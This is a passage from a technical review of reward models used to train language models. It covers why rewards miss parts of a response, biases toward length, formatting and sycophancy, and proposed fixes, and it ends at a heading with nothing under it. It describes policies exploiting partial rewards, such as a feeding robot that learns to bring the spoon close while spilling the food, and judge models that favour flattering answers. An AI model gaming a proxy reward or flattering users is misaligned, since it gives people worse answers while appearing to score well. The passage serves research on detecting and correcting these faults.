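| 3 points more accurate, 1 point worse in style | 49.5% | 60% | 61% |
| 0.1 points more accurate, 1 point better in style | 1% | 100% | 43% |

The first response in the last row is better on both scores, but the model ranks it lower because of how it fits the first two rows. In those rows, the majority is 60% whether the gap in accuracy is 1 point or 3, so the best fit gives accuracy almost no weight (0.05). The more accurate response is one style point worse in both rows, so the model can match the 60% only by giving style a negative weight (−0.28). A reward of accuracy plus a tenth of style would agree with the majority on every row, but its predicted percentages would be wrong enough to give it a higher loss.

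This failure would not happen if the model could give every response its own independent score. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with complete data, Bradley–Terry training would then rank each response by how often people prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative, so a response that everyone prefers to another would rank higher. The failure occurs because the scores depend on shared parameters, which also allow a reward model to judge new responses.

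The problem does not arise when synthetic labels compare totals exactly and the model can represent the total, because one set of weights then fits every label. With human labels, the problem could affect any rule. The theorem shows that bad cases exist but not how common they are. It also assumes fixed features, whereas developers often train the language model beneath the linear output too. However, Halpern and colleagues cite later work that extends the result to richer models.

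### What optimisation does with a partial reward

How much a partial reward matters depends on how the policy can respond to it. Suppose a policy can spread 10 units of effort over ten parts of a response, and the reward model counts only five of those parts. Effort on the other five parts earns no reward, so the policy puts 2 units into each part that counts. The table compares this with an even spread of 1 unit per part, for three ways the true value could depend on effort.

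| True value | Even spread | Five parts only |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the efforts | 10 | 10 |
| Sum of the square roots of the efforts | 10 | 7.1 |
| Smallest effort | 1 | 0 |

With a plain sum, the partial reward does no harm, because a unit of effort adds the same value to any part. The square roots represent diminishing returns, so the first unit of effort on a part adds more than the second. In that case, moving all the effort to the rewarded part raises the learned reward from 5 to 7.1 but lowers the true value from 10 to 7.1. If the response is only as good as its weakest part, the same shift makes it worthless.

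Weighting the parts unevenly does less harm than leaving some out. If the model gives the five favoured parts six times the weight of the others, a policy facing diminishing returns puts about 1.95 units into each favoured part and 0.05 into each of the rest, for a true value of 8.1. Even a small weight leads the policy to put a little effort into a neglected part, and that little effort adds a lot of value.

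The loss can also be far larger than in this example. McKinney and colleagues cite a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that when a reward covers only some of the things that matter, the outcome with the highest reward can have an arbitrarily low true value. The result holds under conditions similar to diminishing returns and increasing effort for each further gain. For example, if each part were worth the logarithm of the effort spent on it, the true value would fall without limit as the effort on the uncounted parts approached zero.

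Tien and colleagues reproduced this failure in a physical task by hiding information about the food from the feeding robot's reward model. The model still received the spoon's distance from the patient's mouth. The robot learned to bring the spoon close but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded in only 4% of attempts. With the food information restored, it succeeded in 97%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% even though its own input left out the food information, so the reward model's inputs mattered far more than the robot's.

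## Local cues and whole-document judgements in language reward models

Reward models trained on real preferences respond to cues ranging from single words, which are local, to the length of the whole response, which depends on every word. A model that prefers long responses is therefore relying on the wrong total, which is a different fault from ignoring most of the text.

### Single words

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters to score every possible one-token response to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Because they scored each model's whole vocabulary, about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, they didn't have to guess in advance which words might matter.

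A 2-billion-parameter model based on Gemma gave its highest score, about 4.6, to "LOVE". Its lowest scores, around −9.6, went to words for sexual violence, "Hitler" and racial slurs. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest. Most of its lowest-scoring tokens were fragments of computer code, but the second-lowest was "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that terms for minority groups appear often in the rejected responses of safety training data, so the models learn to penalise the terms themselves, which would make the terms shortcuts.

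Common words also tended to score higher in eight of the ten models on the "greatest thing" prompt, and in five after the team controlled for common words often being positive. A reward model starts as a language model trained to predict likely text, and it may retain some of that bias towards likely words.

To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used a website where volunteers had made 1.8 million comparisons between things, people and concepts. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between a model and the volunteers was 0.29, so they ordered about 65% of pairs the same way. Two reward models ordered about 78% of pairs the same way as each other. On average, the models ranked "Black people" 6,591st of roughly 7,500 items, while the volunteers put it near 200th. The volunteers aren't a representative sample and saw pictures as well as words, but neither fact easily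 explains a gap that large.

A one-token response has no parts to add up, so these scores can't show how a model combines words. A word that scores badly alone might do no harm in a paragraph that gives it a suitable context. The team also searched for longer strings, using an algorithm that swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. With the same prompt and Gemma model, "LOVE" between the double asterisks that mark bold text scored 9.0, almost 4.5 points more than "LOVE" alone and nearly a third of the distance between the best and worst single tokens. When the prompt no longer asked for one word, one of the highest-scoring strings ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!", so pleasant fragments can evidently earn a high score without forming a grammatical sentence.

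### Five cues compared with people's choices

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five cues in full responses: length, structure (mainly list formatting), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each cue, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to contain more of the cue, then rewrote that version to contain less of it. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that both would have the side effects of rewriting.

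Three people judged each pair. Removing ties and evenly split votes left 85 to 98 pairs per cue. The table gives averages for four reward models trained on the same preference dataset.

| Cue | Models prefer the version with more of it | People prefer it | Models disagree with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | 12.6% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | under 44% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% |
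| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often | over 50% |
| Sycophancy | slightly less often than people | about 50% | 40.6% |

The limit of 44% for length follows from the other four rows and the average disagreement over all five cues, which was 39.4%.

People usually preferred the shorter answer, while the models usually preferred the longer one. This overall difference is stronger evidence than the disagreement on individual pairs, because people also disagreed with each other. The published agreement rates imply that all three judges agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs, compared with 57% of the vagueness pairs. Changing one person's vote could therefore have changed the "human" answer on most length pairs.

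Length did not settle the models' choices by itself, since they still preferred the shorter version in 40% of pairs. If their choices had been unrelated to people's, the two would have disagreed on

0.601 × 0.663 + 0.399 × 0.337 = 53%

of pairs. The actual figure was under 44%, which suggests that the models picked up some of what people valued in these answers. For jargon, unrelated choices would produce 49% disagreement, and the models did no better than that.

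The edits didn't always change only the intended feature. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example for length, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise, while the long one adds a recommended duration and an effect on stress hormones. A model that prefers the long version may be rewarding the extra information, so it is harder to call each such preference a mistake, though people shown the same pairs still tended to choose the shorter answer.

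The training data may partly explain the biases. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, when only one response used list formatting, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time; when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. On the edited pairs, the average correlation between a cue and the preferred response was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models may exaggerate small imbalances in their data. The jargon result fits this conclusion especially well, although they did not test it by training models on data with different imbalances.

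They also had three language models judge which response was better. These models preferred the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, far more often than people or the trained reward models did. Their choices also differed from people's most on length and vagueness.

### Length as the wrong total

These cues depend on the text in different ways. A reader can spot bold markers or a bulleted list from a few tokens, and may spot sycophancy from an opening compliment. Vagueness is usually spread over many claims, but a reader can still judge each claim separately. Length is a sum in which each token counts as 1.

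A reward model can detect length without being good at adding. An explicit reward model calculates its reward at the last token, where the positional encoding can indicate how many tokens came before. Its length bias therefore doesn't show whether it can add up the merits of a response.

Suppose response A makes five good points in 100 words, and response B makes four in 200 words. The right reward is the number of good points. One faulty model calculates

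points + 0.02 × words,

which gives A a score of 7 and B a score of 8. Another faulty model looks only at the number of words. Both choose B, but the first has learned the right total and then added something to it, while the second knows nothing about the points.

Pairs that vary length but keep the content fixed measure only the weight a model gives to length, so they can't distinguish the two models. Pairs that fix the length at 150 words and vary the number of good points would distinguish them, because the first model would always be right and the second would always tie. Bharadwaj and colleagues' test varies the cue and is good evidence that reward models give length too much weight, but it doesn't show how well they total anything else.

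### Which comparisons a reward model has to memorise

A reward model with a strong length bias will get many new pairs wrong when people preferred the shorter response, but it can still learn to order such pairs correctly if they are in its training data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, used this difference between new and training pairs to distinguish comparisons that reward models learn by a general rule from those they learn one by one.

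They used two collections of conversations in which users had ranked chatbot responses. PRISM provided about 58,000 pairs and Community about 137,000. For each collection they trained the same 1-billion-parameter reward model on 25 different subsets, so that each pair was in the training data 20 times and absent five times. The memorisation score for a pair is

average probability given to the right answer when the pair was in training − average probability when it was not.

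If the models give the preferred response a probability of 0.9 after training on the pair and 0.3 without it, the score is 0.6. If the probability is 0.9 in both cases, the score is 0, because the models learned enough from other pairs to predict the preference.

The team then measured 84 features of each response, including length, complexity, emotion, politeness and whether it did what the user asked. Differences in these features, together with information about users and chatbots, explained 52% of the variation in the held-out probabilities on PRISM and 38% on Community.

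On new pairs, the models relied heavily on length and complexity. They did well when people had preferred the longer or more complex response, but had to memorise many of the cases where people had not. In PRISM, the most strongly memorised group contained very short preferred responses, sometimes a single word. The models also favoured responses that complied with a request and had to memorise the cases where people preferred a refusal.

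Pairs in which people chose the shorter response are conflict pairs that occur naturally in the data. They are therefore stronger evidence than edited pairs for the claim that length often outweighed whatever else the models had learned. But Verhoeven and colleagues did not test whether the models scored the better content higher when responses were matched for length. Some choices of the shorter response may also reflect one user's taste, which no model could have predicted from other users' conversations.

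Two other shortcuts came from how the datasets were made. Responses in PRISM came from 21 chatbots, and the chatbot's identity was the strongest predictor of memorisation. The reward models were not given the chatbots' names, so they must have identified them by their style. In Community, the models did worse on new pairs from users with at most a secondary education. The team found no difference in these users' English proficiency or topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment, so the team suspects that the models memorised something specific to that round.

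Verhoeven and colleagues also argue that reward models waste their capacity for memorisation on easy pairs. When users had rated the preferred response far above the other, training on the pair greatly raised its probability, but such pairs were no easier than others when the models hadn't seen them. On PRISM, however, the training loss included the users' ratings, so it may have pushed the models towards larger reward gaps on those pairs. The loss used for Community had no such term and the pattern appeared there too, which makes that result more convincing. All these findings are associations, and the estimates are noisy because each pair had only five held-out runs, though a larger model from the same family gave similar results.

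### Mistakes inside long responses

Most benchmarks for reward models use responses of tens to hundreds of tokens, short enough that a model could overlook a sentence with little effect. For *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) collected responses that averaged about 3,200 tokens for the preferred ones and 2,700 for the others. They tested more than 20 models, both explicit reward models and generative ones, which are language models that write a verdict. The models had to pick the best of four responses in four of the five categories, and the better of two in the fifth, mathematical reasoning.

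An explicit model with 3 billion parameters had the best overall score, 74.9%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 74.6% and Claude Opus 4 at 74.4%. Huang and colleagues report that generative models are better at judging long mathematical solutions because they can reason in writing before they decide, but not every generative model had this advantage. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90.2% on these solutions, while GPT-4.1 scored 78.4%, slightly below the leading explicit model's 78.7%.

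These scores don't show that the models weighed whole responses correctly, because a bias towards longer responses would also raise them. The preferred responses were longer on average in every category, by about a third in chat and writing and about half in answers based on retrieved documents. Huang and colleagues reasonably reply that a long answer is often better because it contains more useful information. But outside mathematics, GPT-4o scored the responses and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the resulting pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that judges including these two diverged from people in their choices on length, so the labels may contain the same bias as the models being tested.

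The team's second experiment comes much closer to testing whether a reward model uses every part of a response. The team planted a specific factual or safety error at different positions in responses of different lengths, then measured how often each model detected it. Accuracy depended on the error's position for both kinds of model, which would not happen if they gave equal weight to every part of a response. The generative models' accuracy also depended on the length of the response, while the explicit models were robust to length.

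The dependence on position is direct evidence that the models weight parts of a long text unequally. They may have given little weight to the positions where they did worse, or ignored them entirely, since either would have the same effect. Planting a single error also can't show whether the effects of several errors add up. A tester could check this by planting one, two or three equally serious errors in the same response and seeing whether each lowers the reward by a similar amount.

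Generative models also have trouble with fine distinctions. When Huang and colleagues had them score each response separately, the models often gave several responses the same score, which the benchmark counts as wrong. They did much better when given all the responses together and asked to pick one. Tied scores can't show small differences between the responses' totals, even if the model detected them.

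### Cutting, repeating and shuffling

*BabelJudge* (2026) describes a set of edits to whole responses that can test language models used as judges for several faults at once. The edits cut the last sentences, reorder sentences, repeat some of them, change numbers or remove names. Each edit makes the response worse, so a good judge should always prefer the original.

Some of these edits would detect a judge that counts words, but they don't necessarily distinguish it from one that scores each sentence separately and adds the scores. The table shows how each judge would respond if every original sentence had a positive score.

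| Edit | Judge that counts words | Judge that adds sentence scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the last sentences | Prefers the original | Prefers the original |
| Repeat some sentences | Prefers the edited version | Prefers the edited version |
| Shuffle the sentences | Ties | Ties |
| Make some numbers wrong | Ties | Prefers the original if it spots the errors |

*BabelJudge* treats a preference for repeated sentences as a sign that the judge rewards length. The judge might instead be adding up merits and counting repeated ones twice. To avoid double counting, it has to compare each sentence with the earlier ones. Shuffling doesn't test whether the judge adds up merits, since a sum doesn't depend on order.

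Language models represent sentence order in a form that a reward model could use. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) shuffled the sentences in documents without changing their word counts, then examined the internal vectors of Qwen3.5-27B after a prompt about coherence. The more sentences were out of place, the more the vectors changed relative to the changes caused by harmless paraphrases. Training determines whether an explicit reward model's score depends on the part of the vector that reflects order.

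Judging coherence is harder for language models than representing it. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 models as judges of factuality, coherence, relevance and preference, rewording their instructions without changing the meaning. Coherence had the fewest accurate judges, and judgements of it varied most with the wording. Converting the coherence ratings to yes-or-no verdicts removed 58.6% of the wording's effect, so more of the instability came from choosing an exact rating than from deciding whether a text was broadly coherent.

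Reward models for mathematics can also rely too much on coherence. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that their scores depend on whether a solution is consistently structured and includes all its steps, but too little on whether it answers the question in the prompt. Consistency is a property of the whole solution, so this failure does not come from relying on one local phrase.

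### Judging a response against a long document

In other tasks the response is short but the material needed to judge it is long, as when a chatbot answers a question about a report. Tang, Ji and colleagues built Long-RewardBench for such tasks in *LongRM* (2025), with documents of up to 128,000 tokens. They took questions, documents and reference answers from existing datasets and had several language models answer the questions. They then ranked the answers using an automatic measure suited to each task, such as ROUGE-L for summaries, which scores how much of the wording matches a reference summary in the same order.

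The benchmark has two tasks. In pairwise comparison, the reward model picks the better of two answers. In the Best-of-N task, it must rank up to four answers correctly. Random guessing would succeed half the time with two answers, a sixth of the time with three and one time in 24 with four. In both tasks, the model must also give an explanation.

Tang and colleagues first tested four generative reward models on questions about single documents and on artificial problems that required longer reasoning. Most models did well with documents under 1,000 tokens, and one was nearly perfect on the document questions. At 4,000 tokens, all four fell below 50%. One of them, Llama-3.3-70B, scored 0% on the reasoning problems at 128,000 tokens.

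A model choosing at random between two answers would get about half right, so random choice does not explain a score of 0%. Tang and colleagues describe scores below 50% as no better than random choice, but they also attribute scores below chance to outputs in the wrong format. They found other failures too, including verdicts that ignored the document and explanations that contradicted the verdict. A model whose explanation favours the right answer may have understood the document but failed to report its choice.

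Results on a wider range of tasks across seven domains show no general decline with length. The table gives accuracy for five models before any training by the team.

| Model | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9% | 57.5% | 64.7% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4% | 59.6% | 69.8% | 80.8% |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | 59.5% | 60.5% | 59.0% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.9% | 44.5% | 45.7% | 36.5% |
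| Gemma-2-27B | 44.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini and Qwen did best on the longest documents. Most of the models the team trained also improved sharply between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, so the questions at that length may have been easier for any model that could produce a valid answer. Gemma's sudden fall to zero looks like a failure to answer at all. The benchmark is therefore useful for finding out which models can function as judges of long inputs, but the change in accuracy with length is weak evidence of how much of a document they use.

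Many of the questions probably don't require the whole document. To create reliable training labels, Tang and colleagues identified the few passages that mattered for a judgement, had a strong model judge the answers using only those passages, and then put the remaining text back. This works only if the remaining text doesn't affect the verdict. Finding the right paragraph in 128,000 tokens is difficult, but it requires searching the document rather than adding up evidence from all of it.

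### Counting over a whole document

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on questions that do require totals. The synthetic half of the benchmark joins many short texts, such as positive or negative messages, into one long input. The model has to classify the texts without seeing any labels, then answer questions about the whole collection, such as which label is most common, how many texts with that label a certain user wrote, or whether the label became more common after a certain date. The questions in the other half are about transcripts of a role-playing show and cover, for example, dice rolls over one or more episodes.

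The individual classifications are easy, because the team chose simple datasets and removed the few texts that two weaker models both got wrong. Even so, most models scored below 50% with inputs of 128,000 tokens. On the synthetic half, Gemini 3 Pro was well ahead of the other models on shorter inputs, but only about level with Claude Sonnet by 256,000 tokens. Bertsch and colleagues traced the difficulty to finding the relevant texts and combining the results, not to labelling them. In October 2026, *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reported that frontier models had still not saturated the synthetic half.

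Some scores were low because the model did not finish its answer. DeepSeek-R1 did worse than a simple guessing rule on the synthetic questions, and 56.3% of a sample of its outputs contained no answer. It often tried to write out a label for every text and ran out of space. Gemini models also exceeded their output limits more often as the inputs grew. A setting that allowed more reasoning helped GPT-5-nano only up to about 64,000 tokens.

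Oolong measures how well a model answers questions, which is not the same as how well it rewards responses. Its scoring rule for numerical answers is

score = 0.75^|true count − answer|,

so an answer that is off by ten earns only 0.06. A judge that compares two documents with true counts of 60 and 30 could make an error of ten on each and still rank them correctly. Poor scores on exact counts therefore don't imply equally poor comparisons of totals.

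A high score on Oolong also would not guarantee a good reward model. Oolong tells the model which quantity to count and lets it work through the texts in writing before it answers. An explicit reward model gets no such instruction and must produce its score in a single pass. Preference training would have to teach it both which features to total and how to total them, but the people whose choices are used in that training often prefer longer or better-formatted responses for reasons unrelated to the count.

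## Ways to make a reward use the whole input

If a reward model doesn't learn what to total from ordinary preference data, the most direct fix is to change the comparisons. Random actions and an exploration bonus changed them for DRLHP on LargestSum, and results improved with the same kind of reward model. An experimenter who knows the right rule can also build pairs that a partial rule ranks incorrectly.

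### Pairs that isolate one part

Suppose a reward model scores a list by a weighted sum of its numbers and should rank lists by their totals. Comparing two lists that differ only in their seventh number tests only that number's weight. A model that ignores the seventh number gives both lists the same reward, so the Bradley–Terry loss produces a strong gradient to increase that weight, however well the model ranks other pairs.

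These pairs show that every weight should be positive, but not that the weights should be equal. That requires pairs in which one number goes up and another goes down. If one list has 0.11 more in position i and 0.10 less in position j, its total is slightly higher, and the model ranks it correctly only if wᵢ is more than 0.91 times wⱼ. Adding the mirror-image pair means the two weights must be within 10% of each other. Reordering constrains all the weights at once, because a weighted sum gives a list and all its shuffled copies the same reward only if the weights are equal. Equal weights could all be zero, so the model still needs ordinary comparisons.

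For text, an experimenter could write two versions of an answer that differ only in formatting and label them a tie, which pushes the weight on formatting towards zero. Pairs with the same length and style, where only one answer contains an error, would raise the weight on correctness. Both kinds of pair require changing one feature of an answer without changing others, which is difficult in prose because, for example, a longer answer usually says more.

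Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use edited responses without adding them to the training data as new comparisons. Their method has four steps:

1. Before training, simple rules edit the preferred response in each pair to neutralise formatting, verbosity, tone or stock phrases. In mathematics and code, the edits must keep elements such as numbers.
2. During training, the current reward model compares the edited response with the same rejected one.
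3. The pair's sensitivity is the average change in the reward margin, plus a penalty for edits that make the model prefer the rejected response.
4. The pair's weight in the loss becomes 1 minus its sensitivity, with a minimum of 0.1.

If a response leads by 1.0 and its unformatted version leads by 0.6, the sensitivity is 0.4 and the pair gets a weight of 0.6.

Suppose people chose the better-formatted response in 90% of pairs. If all of those pairs fall to the minimum weight of 0.1 and the others keep a weight of 1, the better-formatted response wins only 47% of the weighted total (0.09 out of 0.19), so formatting hardly predicts the label. But if people always chose the better-formatted response, the model would have no other pairs from which to learn anything else.

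Liu and colleagues trained two sizes of the Qwen3 language model on a human preference dataset, with and without the reweighting. The table gives accuracy on three benchmarks. One of them, RM-Bench, includes Easy pairs, where the better response has the more polished style, and Hard pairs, where the worse response has the more polished style.

| Model and training | RM-Bench Easy | RM-Bench Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
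|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, Bradley–Terry | 91.3% | 41.3% | 69.0% | 83.2% | 63.5% |
| 4 billion parameters, DynaCF | 91.1% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 85.5% | 66.1% |
| 8 billion parameters, Bradley–Terry | 90.3% | 49.8% | 72.2% | 86.9% | 67.9% |
| 8 billion parameters, DynaCF | 90.4% | 54.4% | 74.2% | 87.5% | 68.0% |

On the Hard pairs, which are conflict pairs for style, the smaller model improved from below the guessing rate of 50% to exactly that rate. It scored 78.2% on pairs with matching styles, so conflicting styles still lowered its accuracy by about 28 percentage points. When the team calculated the sensitivities only once, before training, overall accuracy on RM-Bench fell to 66.4%, below that of ordinary training, because an untrained model's sensitivities don't reliably predict which cues it will use later.

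DynaCF's edits all concern presentation. A reward model that did not use the middle third of each response would react to them no more than a model that used the whole response, so DynaCF would not correct that fault.

### Penalising a cue in the loss

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, measure suspected cues directly and change the loss. A program measures length and the variety of words, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. The loss for a pair in which A is the better response becomes

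−ln σ(r(A) − r(B) − λ₁K) + λ₂ Σ (correlation between the reward and each cue)².

K is close to 1 when the two responses have similar cues and close to 0 when the cues differ, so the model has to separate similar-looking responses by a slightly wider margin. The last term penalises any correlation between reward and cue within a training batch. Since λ₁ never exceeds 0.1, the K term can increase the gradient from a pair by at most about 11%, so the correlation penalty probably matters more.

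On RewardBench, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 87.8%, against 84.7% for a Bradley–Terry model built on the same language model and 87.0% for the best earlier method in their comparison. Its rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy across the responses in RM-Bench. But it scored 90.6% on the Easy pairs and only 46.9% on the Hard ones, so it still tended to prefer the more polished response.

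One possible reason is that a correlation over all responses mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt. Suppose answers of 100 and 200 words to one prompt receive rewards of 1 and 2, and answers of 300 and 400 words to another receive 0.5 and 1.5. The correlation between length and reward is zero, even though the longer answer to each prompt receives the higher reward. Alternatively, the model may have relied on formatting, which Ye and colleagues do not describe measuring.

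Choosing which cues to penalize is risky. Ye and colleagues' list includes GPT-4o's ratings of creativity and helpfulness, but penalizing the correlation between reward and helpfulness discourages the model from rewarding what most developers want. Similarly, if longer responses really did contain more good points, penalizing the correlation with length would discourage the model from rewarding the total number of good points.

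### Removing a cue from a trained model

A developer can also correct a reward model without retraining it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, call their method mechanistic reward shaping. They collect pairs of texts that differ in one cue, such as a concise and a wordy version of the same correct solution, and record the model's final vector h for each. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that represents the cue. They then replace h with

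h − (p·h)p,

which removes the part of h that lies along p. The linear output u can no longer respond to that direction.

The faulty reward in the earlier example was points + 0.02 × words. If h contains the number of good points and the length in hundreds of words, u is (1, 2). Response A is (5, 1) and scores 7, while response B is (4, 2) and scores 8. If p is (0, 1), removing it leaves scores of 5 and 4, which is the right order. But if the wordy examples also made more good points, p might be (0.6, 0.8). The corrected scores would then be −1.36 for A and −0.8 for B, so B would still score higher. If h didn't contain the number of good points, no choice of p could recover it.

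Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. An older one strongly favoured long responses, and removing the length direction cut the rank correlation between its reward and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. Several newer models instead penalised wordy correct answers, probably because their developers had overcorrected. When the models picked the best of 64 solutions to school mathematics problems, removing the length direction cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length within a problem from 0.076 to 0.007 and raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

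The method also reduced a bias against hedged answers. Before the correction, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer began with an expression of uncertainty. The method worked poorly for sycophancy. On questions the models could answer correctly, a user's wrong suggestion led them to prefer the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement also reduced agreement with users who were right.

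Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction, and was also 69.3% with all the corrections combined. Fein and colleagues' statistical test rules out a loss of more than 5 points, but 5 points is about the full spread among the top five models on the leaderboard, so the small measured drop is more reassuring than the test.

None of these three repairs has been tested on a rule that requires a total. The tests covered cues such as length, tone, hedging and flattery. A good result on them means that the reward depends less on features it should ignore, but it may still use only part of the relevant information.

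### Asking which features mattered

A comparison between two items provides one bit of information about all their features. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) collected more information by asking people to compare mushrooms with six features, such as colour, shape and smell. People said which mushroom they preferred overall, which they preferred on each feature, and which features had decided their choice.

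The reward is a weighted sum of feature scores, and the training loss gives equal weight to the overall comparisons and the feature comparisons. When a person doesn't mention a feature, the algorithm also creates a new pair by swapping that feature's values between the two items and keeping the label. For example, if someone prefers (0, 1) to (10, 2) and says that only the first feature mattered, the algorithm adds the label that (0, 2) beats (10, 1). With weights w₁ and w₂, the original pair requires 10w₁ + w₂ to be negative and the new one requires 10w₁ − w₂ to be negative, so together they limit how large w₂ can be in either direction.

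Peng and colleagues first used simulated labelers whose rewards depended on one, three or all six features. The full method learned an accurate reward from fewer comparisons than the usual loss did, and its advantage was greatest when only one feature counted. It also did better on a flight-booking task with eight features, where GPT-4 extracted the relevant features from people's written descriptions. Results were similar in a study where 36 people received a reward function and applied it to mushrooms. Those who wrote descriptions didn't take significantly longer than those who only made comparisons, although groups of 12 are too small to rule out a moderate difference.

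The version with six relevant features tests a global rule, since every feature affects the answer. But Peng and colleagues gave the model each feature separately and built the sum into it, so their results show that richer labels help find the weights, not that they make a network learn to add.

Swapping can also produce false labels when the correct reward is a sum. Suppose a labeler correctly prefers (0.6, 0.9) to (0.3, 0.2), since the totals are 1.5 and 0.5, but mentions only the first number. Swapping the second numbers produces a new pair in which (0.6, 0.2) is labeled better than (0.3, 0.9), even though the totals are now 0.8 and 1.2. People often name only the most striking reason for a choice, so this method could train the reward model to ignore inputs that matter.

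### Adding up separate scores

A rubric lists criteria, such as "gives the correct date" or "explains the cause", and assigns points to each. A person or a model marks each criterion separately, and a program adds the points, so the total includes every criterion. The rubric can still omit something important or count one merit under two criteria.

Explicit sums also accumulate small biases. A bias of 0.02 in each score adds 2 to the total over 100 parts and 8 over 400. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 are five times as large, but many of them cancel, so they typically change the total by only about 0.1 × √100 = 1 over 100 parts and 2 over 400. A shared bias cancels when the two responses being compared have the same number of parts. But if one has 100 parts and the other 50, the bias gives the longer one an extra point, and a policy can raise its reward further by adding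 parts.

Averaging stops this growth, but leaving out a good part of a response can then raise the reward if that part scores below the response's average.

### Sum, product, minimum or last step

Process reward models score each step of a solution, usually to a math problem, and a fixed rule combines the scores. The table shows the results of four such rules on three invented solutions. Every step not mentioned has a score of 0.98.

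| Solution | Sum | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, one scored 0.5 | 9.32 | 0.932 | 0.417 | 0.50 |
| 50 steps, all scored 0.98 | 49.00 | 0.980 | 0.364 | 0.98 |
| 50 steps, one scored 0.02 | 48.04 | 0.961 | 0.007 | 0.02 |

The sum and the mean both rank a solution that almost certainly contains an error above one with a single doubtful step. The product and the minimum rank the solution with the likely error last, which is correct if one false step ruins a proof. But the product also ranks the short, doubtful solution above the long, clean one. That is correct if each 0.98 reflects an independent 2% chance of error, but not if the model never scores a step above 0.98.

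The minimum is less sensitive to length but still affected by it. If scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest of 100 equally good steps will be about 0.25 too low on average, compared with 0.15 for 10 steps. The minimum is also the same whether there is one bad step or five equally bad ones, so it would be a poor way to total merits.

In practice, the differences between ways of combining step scores are often small. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which used human labels for each step, found the product slightly better than the minimum but noted that the product is biased against long solutions. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found the mean slightly ahead and the maximum poor, since one excellent step can't make up for an error elsewhere. For problems with images, *Grounding the Score* (2026) got the best or nearly the best results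 with the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n scores, which removes most of the effect of length.

The best rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared human labels with automatic ones. To make an automatic label, a language model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the label records whether, or how often, it reaches the right answer. The label therefore predicts success rather than judging whether the step is correct. Suppose a correct solution to a hard problem has scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The early scores are low because most of the work remained, so the product of 0.27 is misleading and the last score of 0.9 is the best summary.

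Zhang and colleagues found that using the last step's score worked better than taking the product or minimum of the step scores when the labels were generated automatically, but worse when people or a language model judged each step. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) and *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) report the same pattern. However, a rule that uses only the last score relies on the network to carry forward information from earlier steps, so the rule itself no longer guarantees that every step affects the reward.

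### Picking answers without checking steps

Zhang and colleagues also measured whether the scorers checked the steps, using two tests. In the first, the scorers had to pick the best of eight solutions. In the second, ProcessBench, they had to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. ProcessBench uses the F1 measure described earlier.

| Scorer | Best of eight | Finding wrong steps |
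|---|---|---|
| Steps, automatic labels (7 billion parameters) | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Steps, human labels (7 billion parameters) | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| Whole solution (72 billion parameters) | 68.9% | 38.9 |
| Steps, filtered labels (72 billion parameters) | 69.3% | 78.3 |

For the filtered labels, the team kept only solutions where the automatic method and a language model agreed on where the error was. The two largest models were almost equally good at picking solutions, but one was twice as good at finding errors. Finding errors was a less natural task for the whole-solution model, which had to score partial solutions to do it. Even so, the results show that a scorer can be good at picking correct answers without checking every step.

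Several step scorers had shifted towards scoring only the final answer. Four of them gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. Scoring each step separately therefore doesn't ensure that each score reflects its own step.

### Training a policy on step scores

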